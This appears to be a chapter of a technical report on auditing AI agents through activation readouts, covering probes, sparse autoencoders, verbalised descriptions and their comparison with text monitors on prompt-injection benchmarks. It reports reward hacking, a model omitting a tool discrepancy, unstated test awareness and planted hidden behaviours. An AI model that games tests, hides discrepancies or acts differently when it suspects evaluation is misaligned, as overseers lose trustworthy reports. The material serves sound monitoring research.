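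OpenAI has a similar restriction for a different reason. Its models can reuse earlier reasoning only within the same family, and the API leaves that reasoning out when a customer switches to another family. If OpenAI has withdrawn the model that issued the refund, a test on its successor would have neither the original weights nor the original reasoning. The shop should run such tests soon after an incident, while the model is still available.

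## Taking a readout from a model's activations

A recording of a model's activations contains thousands of unlabelled numbers, which the auditor has to turn into a score, a label or a description. What she can conclude from the result depends on when she recorded the activations, which text they came from, and which method she used to interpret them.

### From the run to a stored readout

The work takes six steps:

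1. Choose the decision point, which is the moment in the run at which to read the activations.
2. Reproduce the exact context the model had at that moment, unless the runtime copied the activations live.
3. Choose the layer and the token position.
4. Run the model on the context and copy the activations as it computes them.
5. Convert them into a readout.
6. Store the readout with a record of how the auditor obtained it.

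There are three natural decision points in the refund example:

| Decision point | In the refund trace | What a readout might help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| After untrusted content | The customer's message has entered the context | Did text from outside change what the model is likely to do? |
| Before tool selection | The order lookup is back, and the model hasn't written its next call | Is the model about to pay, and does its state encode the limit? |
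| Before execution | The model has written the refund call, and the runtime hasn't carried it out | Is something wrong with this call? |

In an experiment with AgentDojo, Gao read the activations just after the agent received a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Tatsat and Shater read the activations before the agent selected a tool. Once the model has written the call, the runtime can also apply the ordinary checks to the call's arguments. An earlier reading gives more warning, but the model can still change what it does, especially if it reasons before it acts. For such a model, the auditor could take one reading before the reasoning and another after.

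### Why the context has to be exact

With fixed weights, a model's activations depend only on its input:

**h** = f(**x**)

The list of activations at the chosen layer and token is **h** = f(**x**), where **x** is the complete context. An auditor who has the exact **x** and the same weights can recompute **h** months later, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If she has only a reconstruction **x′**, she can accurately compute f(**x′**), but the agent may never have processed that context.

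Suppose compaction removed the $200 rule from the agent's context before the payment. The auditor rebuilds the context from the chat history and the memory store, which puts the rule back. A probe that detects the rule now gives a high score, so she wrongly concludes that the model had the rule and ignored it. The score is accurate for the rebuilt context, but the model didn't have that context when it made the payment.

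The effects of smaller differences, such as a changed date or reordered tool definitions, are hard to predict, so the auditor can build several plausible versions of the context and compare the readouts. If the score barely changes, the uncertain details probably don't matter much, although this check fails if every version contains the same mistake.

Gao verified that the reconstructed prompt was exact at all 602 decision points in the AgentDojo test. An early version of the setup had a marker in the prompt that identified the test case. A probe could have learned to recognise these markers, so before collecting any data for the monitors, Gao replaced them with one that was the same everywhere.

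### Layer, position and cost

The best layer to read depends on the purpose. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) compared layers for twelve categories of company rules. Violations of information-leakage rules stood out most in early layers, and violations of transaction rules in middle to late layers. The auditor should compare layers on examples kept separate from the test set, because choosing the layer with the best test result would make the readout look better than it is. Gao fixed the layer in advance, using layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

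Researchers usually take the readout at the last token before the decision, because its activations can draw on everything earlier in the context. Some average over several tokens instead, which makes the readout depend less on the exact wording at the end but can dilute a signal that appears at only one token.

Copying activations adds very little delay. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, Gao measured no resolvable delay when the model processed one request at a time, which took about 26 milliseconds. With eight requests at once, copying added 0.067% to the processing time. The data from one layer took up 4 to 41 MiB (a MiB is roughly a megabyte), depending on the length of the text. These figures don't include computing a score from the activations or storing them long-term, and a large commercial serving system could behave differently. But the figures suggest that delay is a poor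 reason not to record one layer.

The record stored with a readout should identify the model weights, the exact input, the layer, the token position, any averaging, and the version of the probe or other method. It should also state whether the activations came from the live run, an exact replay or a reconstruction. Gao stores hashes of the model, the prompt template and the data, so a later reader can check that none of them has changed. A hash doesn't prove that the activations came from that input. Confirming that requires running the model again, and Gao's published files allow others to recompute the scores but not the activations.

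### Linear probes

The probe from the first section computes a score σ(**w**·**h** + b), with weights fitted to labelled examples. For each example i, let y_i be 1 if the property is present and 0 if it isn't, and let p_i be the probe's score. Training looks for the **w** and b that minimise

−Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ · penalty(**w**)

The sum is large when the probe gives confident wrong answers. The penalty discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred refund conversations perfectly by using coincidental patterns. One common penalty, the lasso, adds up the absolute values of the weights and makes many of them exactly zero.

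The output is a number between 0 and 1, or one number per class if there are several. Its meaning depends entirely on the labels. An auditor who labels conversations by whether the approval rule was in the context gets a detector of that rule. To predict unapproved payments, she would have to label the conversations by whether one followed. The same conversation can score high on the rule detector and low on the payment predictor.

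### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe's weights don't explain what it has picked up on, because a single activation rarely corresponds to one recognisable idea. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text:

**f** = φ(**W**_enc **h** + **b**_enc)

**ĥ** = **W**_dec **f** + **b**_dec

The first line is the encoder, where φ leaves only a few features active. The second is the decoder, which approximates the original activations from those features. Training adjusts both to bring **ĥ** close to **h** with as few active features as possible, and needs no labels. The public autoencoders that Tatsat and Shater used for GPT-OSS 20B turn 2,880 activations per layer into more than 100,000 features.

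An auditor gets a list of unnamed active features and their strengths. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model summarise what they have in common. Tatsat and Shater obtained labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "password creation, security management" this way, and they treat them as aids to interpretation, not definitive names. An active feature labelled "formal policy language", for example, wouldn't prove that the shop's model had understood the refund rule.

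### Distance from compliant conversations

Rachmil and colleagues measure how far a conversation lies from examples that complied with the rules. Their method works as follows:

1. Run compliant example conversations through a model and save the activations at the last token.
2. Compute their average **μ** and their covariance **Σ**, a table of how the activations vary together.
3. Find the 15 directions in which the compliant examples vary most.
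4. For a new conversation, measure its distance from the average along each of these directions, and divide by the standard deviation of the compliant examples in that direction. This is called whitening, and can be written **y** = **W**(**h** − **μ**).
5. Compute the length of **y**, which is the compliance score s = √(y₁² + … + y₁₅²). A higher score means a more suspicious conversation.
6. Flag the conversation if s exceeds a threshold.

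In an invented example with two directions, compliant refunds have a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 2 along the second. A new conversation lies 6 units from the average along each. Its whitened values are 0.6 and 3, so its score is √(0.36 + 9) ≈ 3.1. Nearly all of that score comes from the second direction, along which compliant refunds vary less.

The method is "training-free" in the sense that nobody trains a neural network, but it still needs compliant examples to compute **W** and a mixed set with violations to choose the layer and the threshold. Rachmil and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 100 examples for each rule category and used 80% of them, minus the violations, for the whitening step. So few examples can't determine a full covariance across thousands of activations, which is probably why the version with 15 directions did better than a standard distance that uses all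 directions. The method could miss a violation that shows up only in a direction it discards, and it could also give a high score to a compliant but unusual refund.

On DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations under company rules, the method's F1 score ranged from 66.8% to 86.0% across five open models. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and is high only if both are high. On real airline runs from τ-bench, the AUROC was 0.87, but only 25 of these runs contained violations. The threshold from synthetic examples also transferred less well to these runs.

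All five models read the same finished DynaBench conversations, so their activations came from a replay, not from the agent that wrote the text. Rachmil and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a surrogate model can check a closed agent's conversations in under a second. The detector added only 0.03 to 0.05 seconds when it used the activations of the model that had written the conversation.

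### Following risk through a whole run

The methods described so far score a single moment. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates after each step whether the whole run will turn out to be unsafe. (It is unrelated to TRACE, Hagar's logging framework.) A separate observer model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, processes the agent's transcript, and TRACES takes the observer's activations at every agent action.

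TRACES first compresses each list of activations to 256 numbers. It compares them with eight learned patterns, which the researchers call mechanisms, and computes how strongly each one is present. It then adds the change since the previous step and passes everything to a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the run. The output after step t is

q_t = P(the run is unsafe | steps 1 to t)

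The training data label each run as safe or unsafe but don't label individual steps. For safe runs, training pushes every score q_t down. For unsafe runs, it pushes the final scores up, gives earlier steps less weight, and penalises the system if an early step scores higher than a later one. A rising curve is partly a product of this training, so its shape isn't independent evidence that the danger grew.

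The weaker treatment of early steps made early alerts more accurate. On ATBench, a benchmark of agent runs, the Llama version flagged 41.4% of unsafe runs before their last step, and 75.9% of its early alerts were correct. When the researchers labelled every step of an unsafe run as unsafe, early detection rose to 86.9%, but only 56.6% of early alerts were correct, which is not much better than guessing because about half the test runs were unsafe.

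In one example, an agent collecting business data began to use access tokens and account details, then created a checkout session without confirmation. The score rose sharply at step 6, before the checkout. The researchers also examined the steps at which each mechanism was strongest. One responded mainly when agents received irrelevant web pages and carried on anyway, and 96.7% of its strongest examples came from unsafe runs. Readouts like these could help an auditor decide which part of a long transcript to read first.

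### Words the model is disposed to say

An auditor who doesn't know in advance what to look for can't label examples of it. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), translates activations into a ranked list of words without labeled examples. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's output at that point or later in the text.

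For layer ℓ, researchers compute the derivative of the last layer's activations with respect to those at layer ℓ. They average it over many token positions and a thousand ordinary prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t, for every position t and every t′ from t onwards

The result is one square matrix per layer, called the average Jacobian. To read an activation, the lens skips the remaining layers and uses this matrix instead:

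lens(**h**_ℓ) = softmax(**W**_U norm(J_ℓ **h**_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activations, **W**_U is the matrix that produces the model's logits, and softmax turns these into probabilities. The older logit lens applies **W**_U directly to the middle layers and often produces gibberish in early layers, because the model represents information differently there. The derivative is averaged over prompts because a derivative from one prompt would mix what the activation generally makes the model likely to output with how the model uses it in that particular text.

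When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. It listed "secretly" and "trick" for a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code. In the shop's case, if "approval" appeared near the top of the list just before the refund call, that would be a good reason to look more closely. It would mean that the model was disposed to mention approval, but it wouldn't establish that the model knew the rule applied to this order.

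The word's absence would be much weaker evidence, because the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token and misses most of what the model represents. The lists are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next word.

### Descriptions in plain language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go from single words to whole paragraphs. Their method uses two further language models. The verbaliser V receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor R receives only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average error:

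L = average of ‖**h** − R(V(**h**))‖²

If the description contains what matters about **h**, the reconstructor should be able to recover **h** from it. In each round of training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns at the same time, by ordinary regression from descriptions to activations.

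The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that the activations come from. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After this step, the two models together recovered 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Some of what a description contains may therefore be just a summary of the context. The training objective also does not require descriptions to be true, and some contain invented details.

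One of the researchers' cases is close to a policy audit. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model was instructed to report tool results accurately, but it answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool call and relied on that. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence an answer, also pointed to a precomputed 491.

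The trace would have shown the mismatch between 492 and 491, but not this explanation for it. The researchers recommend using the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needed in addition to activations | Output | Availability for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | A probability | The auditor trains her own |
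| Sparse autoencoder | A trained autoencoder | Active features with approximate names | Public for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, among others |
| Whitened distance | Compliant examples, plus some violations for calibration | A distance | Public code; tested on five models |
| TRACES | Whole runs labelled safe or unsafe | A risk estimate after each step | Tested with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B as observers |
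| Jacobian lens | Weights to compute derivatives, and ordinary prompts | A ranked list of words | Readouts on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models |
| Natural language autoencoder | A trained verbaliser; a reconstructor to train it | A paragraph of text | Training code and trained versions for several models |

A linear probe is probably the best start for an auditor who has a specific question and a few hundred labelled refunds. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders are more useful when she doesn't yet know what to ask. TRACES and the surrogate version of the whitened distance can process transcripts from closed agents, but they have the same limitation as any replay through another model.

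### A worked example: the Tool-Need and Tool-Risk probes

Tatsat and Shater combine sparse autoencoders with linear probes. Their Tool-Need Probe estimates whether the next step requires a tool, and their Tool-Risk Probe estimates whether the next tool action is low, medium or high risk. They tested both probes on GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

The data came from multi-step agent runs published by NVIDIA. The researchers cut each run into steps and kept only the text available before each decision. They took the label "tool needed" from the dataset's reference action, not from what GPT-OSS or Gemma would have done. They assigned risk labels using groups of keywords and tools. They counted 920 tools that mostly look things up as low risk, 27 that create or write something as medium risk, and 21 for actions such as sending email, deleting an account or running commands as high risk.

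These labels limit what the probe can learn. If the shop used the same scheme, a $20 refund and a $340 refund would have the same risk label because both use the same tool. The labels would give the Tool-Risk Probe no training signal for the $200 limit.

For each step, the researchers then:

1. ran the model on the text and took the activations at the last 32 tokens, from six layers of GPT-OSS or four layers of Gemma;
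2. averaged them over the 32 tokens, separately for each layer;
3. converted each average into features with that layer's autoencoder;
4. joined the features from all layers into one long list;
5. selected the features that best separated the classes, and fitted a probe to them.

For GPT-OSS, the Tool-Need Probe used 200 features. On runs that the researchers had kept out of training, the results were:

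| Tool-Need Probe | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged when a tool was needed | 760 of 1,027 (74%) | 691 of 927 (75%) |
| Flagged when no tool was needed | 225 of 966 (23%) | 284 of 894 (32%) |
| Accuracy with autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |

The last row comes from a simpler probe on the averaged activations, with no autoencoder. It was clearly more accurate for both models, although the two GPT-OSS versions were tested on slightly different numbers of steps. An autoencoder loses some information, and selecting a few hundred features loses more. Tatsat and Shater keep the autoencoder because it lets an auditor inspect what contributed to a warning. That benefit looks modest here. The strongest Tool-Need features have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", so the probe may partly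 be recognising topics where tools are often useful.

When GPT-OSS worked through the held-out runs itself, it failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 75% of these misses, nearly the same share as for all steps that needed a tool. If it were detecting the model's intention to make a call, it should have flagged a smaller share of the misses. The probe therefore seems to detect that a step needs a tool rather than that the model intends to call one. This makes it useful for catching omissions, such as a missing request for approval.

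The Tool-Risk Probe was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, only slightly better than always answering "low", which would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. That baseline is high because most actions were low-risk, including 876 of the 987 GPT-OSS test steps. A better measure is how many high-risk actions the probe recognised. It recognised 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, so it would miss nearly a third of them.

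The researchers also applied both probes, without adjustment, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The Tool-Need Probe agreed with the correct answer in 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. They interpret this as a sign that the signal carries over to new tasks. However, the error rates they report for the models' own behaviour imply that about 88% of these steps needed a tool. Always answering "tool needed" would therefore have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma one. With raw activations, agreement was higher for Gemma (81.9%) and lower for GPT-OSS (84.7%), both below 88%.

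The Tool-Risk Probe transferred poorly, with agreement of 46.6% for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. In one share-trading task, it rated all five steps as high risk. That was correct for placing an order, but two of the other steps only looked up order details and account information. The shop would therefore have to test any probe on its own refund conversations, even one that had done well on a public benchmark.

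### Why ablation in the probe doesn't identify the cause

To find out which features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set the most important ones to zero (ablation) and recomputed the probe's score. Removing ten features from the GPT-OSS probe reversed its answer in 4 of 10 test steps and changed the probability by 0.43 on average. The Gemma probe relied on many more features, and removing 200 of them reversed only 1 answer in 10. Removing random features had almost no effect.

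The ablation changed only the probe's input, so it doesn't show that the ten features made the model call a tool. In an invented example, the sum **w**·**f** + b is 1.0, which gives a probability of 73%. If ten features contribute 2.0 to that sum, removing them leaves −1.0, or 27%, and the probe's answer changes from "tool needed" to "no tool needed". This change follows from the probe's weights. The language model never ran again, so its next action couldn't have changed. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave the causal test to future work.

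A causal test has to change the model's activations and let the model continue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to name an odd number, but it could see from its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. Without intervention, it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of its activations and used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change in the activations. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random one.

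For the refund, the auditor could strengthen the model's representation of the approval rule just before the model selects a tool, let it continue, and repeat this many times. If the model called `request_approval` more often than after random changes of the same size, she would have evidence that this representation influences the decision. To investigate whether it also influenced the decision in the original run, she would have to start from that run's exact context.

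## Testing whether a readout tells more than the logs

Getting activations takes effort or bargaining power, so a probe has to beat a classifier that reads the logs the auditor already has, not just score well. In theory, a probe can't beat a perfect reader of complete logs, and experiments against imperfect readers have had mixed results.

### The information ceiling

Gao proves the theoretical limit. Let O be everything the model has processed up to the decision point, including its own reasoning so far. Let A be the activations at that point, and Y the event the auditor wants to predict, such as an unapproved refund. With fixed weights, A = f(O). The result is

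I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much A reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. With H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, the proof takes two lines:

1. Anyone who knows O also knows A = f(O), so H(A | O) = 0 and H(A | O, Y) = 0.
2. Therefore I(Y; A | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, Y) = 0.

The activations A are a function f(O) of the text O, so any alarm rule h(A) is also a rule on the text, h(f(O)). An analyst who can apply any rule to O can therefore do at least as well as one who has only A.

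Real auditors have no such analyst, so a probe may still need less compute to run or fewer labelled refunds than a text classifier. Gao notes that proving either advantage requires a learning curve or a comparison with equal resources, and doesn't claim to provide either for the paper's four tests.

A probe can also give a warning before the model writes its tool call, which is an advantage over a filter that scans the model's output. But a text classifier could run on the context just as early.

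The ceiling does not apply when the auditor has only part of the text, for example because the provider hides the model's reasoning or the shop has deleted the customer's messages.

### Exposure and commitment

For an attack on an agent to succeed, the harmful instruction has to reach the model's context (exposure), and the model has to act on it (commitment). Suppose some customers write "your manager has already approved this" in their refund requests. Usually the agent checks and finds no approval, but sometimes it pays without checking. A probe that only detects the sentence would flag every unapproved payment that followed it, but also every conversation in which the agent read the sentence and behaved correctly.

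Sinha tested for this confusion with 40 office tasks from AgentDojo. Each task appeared once without an attack and six times with an attack, each with a different goal, for a total of 280 cases. In one task, the user asks when her next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to send an email first. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the next tool call in each case, but the calls were not executed. A case counted as unsafe if the call used a tool that served the attacker's goal. The model made an unsafe call in 141 cases and stayed safe in 99 cases with an attack. The other 40 cases had no attack. The unsafe call always came at the third step, so a monitor could give at most two steps' warning.

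Sinha first trained monitors in the obvious way, on unsafe cases against all the others. One was a probe on the activations. Another was a classifier that read descriptions of the activations from a natural language autoencoder. They raised these alarms before the third step:

| Cases | Probe | Classifier on descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 141 of 141 | 136 of 141 |
| Attacked but safe | 99 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
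| Clean | 18 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

The probe raised the same alarm in every attacked case, including those that stayed safe, so its seemingly perfect first result overstates how well it warns of unsafe outcomes. It ranked attacked-but-safe cases above clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Among attacked cases, its AUROC for predicting which would turn unsafe was only 0.672.

The training data probably explain this. The probe compared each case with the average activations of the "safe" and "unsafe" groups, and clean cases made up 29% of the safe group. If an attack changes the activations a lot, the clean cases would have pulled the safe average away from all attacked cases, so an attacked case that stayed safe would lie closer to the unsafe average.

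A single AUROC for the whole test can hide the problem. A monitor could recognise attacks perfectly but rank the attacked cases at random. It would then score an unsafe case above all 40 clean cases and, on average, half of the 99 attacked-but-safe ones, so its AUROC would be (40 + 49.5)/139 = 0.64. With 400 clean cases, the same monitor would get (400 + 49.5)/499 = 0.90. A tester could therefore make a monitor look much better by adding easy cases.

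### Retraining on attacked cases only

Sinha then trained new monitors to distinguish the 141 unsafe cases from the 99 attacked-but-safe ones, using only the two steps before the call. This time, Sinha also included text baselines. The better one, TF-IDF, counts words and pairs of adjacent words and gives less weight to those that appear in most texts.

| Monitor | AUROC, ordinary folds | AUROC, grouped folds |
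|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe on activations | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| TF-IDF classifier on the visible text | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Simpler word-count classifier (naive Bayes) | 0.793 | 0.673 |
| Classifier on descriptions of activations | 0.570 | 0.565 |

Both the activations and the text contained an early sign of what the model would do. On grouped folds, the activations beat the simpler word-count classifier by 0.12 but barely beat the better text baseline, so a comparison with the word-count classifier alone would have overstated their advantage.

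A fold is a part of the data that the tester holds back from training and uses for testing. With ordinary folds, the yoga question could appear in both the training and the test data, with different attacks. A monitor could then learn that the model tends to give in on this question, without learning anything about attacks. Grouped folds keep all cases with the same user task together, and every monitor in the table did worse with them. Compared directly on grouped folds, the probe was ahead of TF-IDF by 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.097 to 0.111. The two were about equal, but the interval is too wide to rule out a useful difference in either direction.

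Sinha also repeated the experiment with two other open models, each facing 480 attacked cases:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained probe, grouped folds | 0.795 | 0.856 | 0.905 |
| TF-IDF, grouped folds | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.905 |
| First probe: recognising exposure | 1.000 | 0.282 | 0.957 |
| First probe: predicting commitment | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.785 |

The best evidence for activations comes from Mistral, where they led the text baseline by 0.05, although the baseline led by about the same amount on ordinary folds. The last two rows show that the same training recipe produced three different detectors. On Mistral, the first probe mostly ranked clean cases as more dangerous than attacked ones that stayed safe, probably because 313 of its 353 "safe" training cases contained an attack. Telling the detectors apart required measuring exposure and commitment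 separately.

Sinha argues that activations are still better for recognising exposure and for transfer to new situations, but the evidence for both is weak. The probe scored 1.000 on exposure and the best word-count classifier scored 0.908, but Qwen itself scored 0.985 when it read the same text and rated the likelihood of an attack. Sinha tested transfer on travel tasks and on differently worded attacks. A simpler probe beat TF-IDF on the travel tasks (0.837 to 0.717, with only 15 unsafe cases) and lost on the new wordings (0.756 to 0.794). With both sets pooled, the probe scored 0.724 and TF-IDF 0.723.

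Qwen was much worse at predicting its own behaviour. When Sinha showed it the context and asked how likely it was to comply with the attack, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.615, and 0.442 on the new wordings. So this model could recognise an attack without being able to tell whether it would obey. A larger model might judge better, but Sinha didn't test this. The attacks on all three models came from a single benchmark, and no attacker tried to fool the monitors.

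### The same comparison on other tasks

Gao compared text and activations in four settings. The text baselines were often stronger than word counts, and in every setting except the high-stakes inputs they included forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the same text at the same moment.

| What the monitor predicts | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
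| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Whether an AgentDojo agent will carry out an attack | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

Activations improved detection in the first two settings. The refusal result is more convincing because the text baseline included a capable reader. Some test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was just as large on the rest (0.907 to 0.943). A small model's refusals may depend on quirks that a probe can detect but an outside reader can't guess.

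Gao found no reliable gain from adding activations to the text in either agent setting. For the web agent, the AUROC rose by 0.02, with an interval that included zero. For AgentDojo, Gao compared the monitors on the training data before running the test, and the combination did slightly worse than text alone. These two tests are the closest to a policy audit, but both used one 7-billion-parameter model and had few independent cases.

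### Activation scores that need context

A model can be disposed to break a rule and never get the opportunity. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied this in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, using the example of reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score instead of its assigned task. They modified ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, by adding actions such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming that a task was complete. They then trained versions of Qwen on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. They used a classifier on the models' activations to score how much each step resembled reward hacking.

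| Version of Qwen | Average activation score | Steps at which it chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The version with the highest activation score rarely chose the easy grader, and Mix10 chose it more often despite having the lowest score.

The researchers also tried to predict from each step whether the next action would be bad in any way, including invalid or counterproductive. Activation scores alone had an AUROC of 0.565. Entropy, here the model's uncertainty about its next token, did better at 0.601. Combining the internal measures with context, such as the step number and the previous action, raised the AUROC to 0.667. An auditor may be able to estimate entropy without activations if the API returns token probabilities.

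For explicit exploits, activation scores alone had the highest AUROC of any reported combination, 0.769, and adding entropy and context lowered it slightly. Wilhelm and Kao's main conclusion, that activation scores need context, is therefore better supported for bad actions in general than for explicit exploits. One version of the model, Mix50, produced about three quarters of the 184 exploits, so a monitor could score well partly by distinguishing between versions. But activation scores reached 0.834 for Mix50 alone in the best of several settings, so this can't fully explain the result.

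In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a monitor using activations and entropy was better at predicting whether Qwen would buy something next (0.648) than whether it would make a bad purchase (0.596). There were only 30 bad purchases, and the researchers didn't test activations separately from entropy. They also had no text baseline in either environment, because their context features describe the situation without using the words the agent had read.

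For the refund agent, a high score for "likely to skip approval" should count for more when the order is above $200 and the refund tool is available. The runtime has access to both facts and can combine them with the score.

### False content in verbalised readouts

Plain-language descriptions are easier to misread than a probe's score because they can contain convincing details that are wrong. In Sinha's yoga example, descriptions of Qwen's activations mentioned a savings balance, trades and harvesting errors, none of which appeared in the task or the attack. A keyword search for signs of danger in the descriptions did no better than chance and classified two unsafe cases as harmless.

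Some of the loss was sampling noise. With three descriptions of each activation instead of one, the trained classifier's AUROC rose from 0.570 to 0.704. That was still well below the 0.853 that a probe achieved with the activations themselves, so the descriptions had left out much of the relevant information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims more systematically. They generated descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations on ordinary text and had another model check every claim that the text could confirm or refute. Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred across the last ten tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting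 a true claim usually worsened the reconstructed activation more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

These checks only work for claims about the text. If a description of the refund agent mentions a manager's approval, the auditor can look for it in the context, but she has nothing to compare with a claim that the agent intends to hide the payment.

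### Unstated test awareness

The best-known use of these descriptions is detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. This matters to an auditor who stages refund requests, because an agent that recognises a staged request may follow the rules more carefully than it would with a real customer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a programming test of destructive actions, such as deleting important files, in which the descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned any suspicion in that test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

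To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts, generated a description for each token, and had a language model grade whether the description referred to a test. They counted Opus 4.6 as aware in a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model's grades 97% of the time.

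That shows that the grader read the descriptions correctly, but not that the descriptions were true. Nobody can observe directly what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction under three changes:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The rate exceeded 5% on ten evaluations, and in seven of those the model never stated any suspicion. Among 50 internal programming transcripts, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.
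- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question in chemistry into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.
- They added a direction to the model's activations that they had computed by comparing prompts with and without a statement that the model was being tested. In all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.

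The first two changes also alter the text, and an outside reader would probably suspect a test less often in the realistic versions too. The verbaliser, the model that writes the descriptions, might infer from an activation about an exam-like question that the model is being tested, even if the original model did not. The researchers acknowledge this general risk. The third change is better evidence because the prompt stays the same. But the added direction came from prompts about testing, so the result mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect that concept when it is strong.

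A few mistaken descriptions could also change the percentages considerably. If the 50 descriptions per transcript were independent, 26% of transcripts would have at least one that mentioned a test even if only 0.6% of all descriptions did, since 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26. The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the measured rate was lower than the rate of written suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers recommend using the numbers only to compare evaluations or conditions. The difference between SWE-bench Verified and real conversations is probably genuine, but 26% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Claude believed it was in a test.

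An obvious text baseline is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers didn't run this comparison, arguing that the question would prompt new inferences from the whole context and that a deceptive model might lie. Those are good reasons not to treat the model's answer as final, but it would still be useful to know how often it agrees with the readout.

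Descriptions are more convincing when they lead to something researchers can check elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided early on that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. An auditor could use a readout of the refund agent in the same way. For example, if the descriptions kept mentioning an outdated $500 limit, the auditor could search the memory store for it.

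### Finding hidden behaviour in auditing contests

Researchers can also measure what internals add by giving an auditor a model with a planted behaviour and checking whether the auditor finds it. In one such test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. For instance, it put chocolate in every recipe. Another Claude model acted as the auditor and had to find the underlying reason for such habits. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

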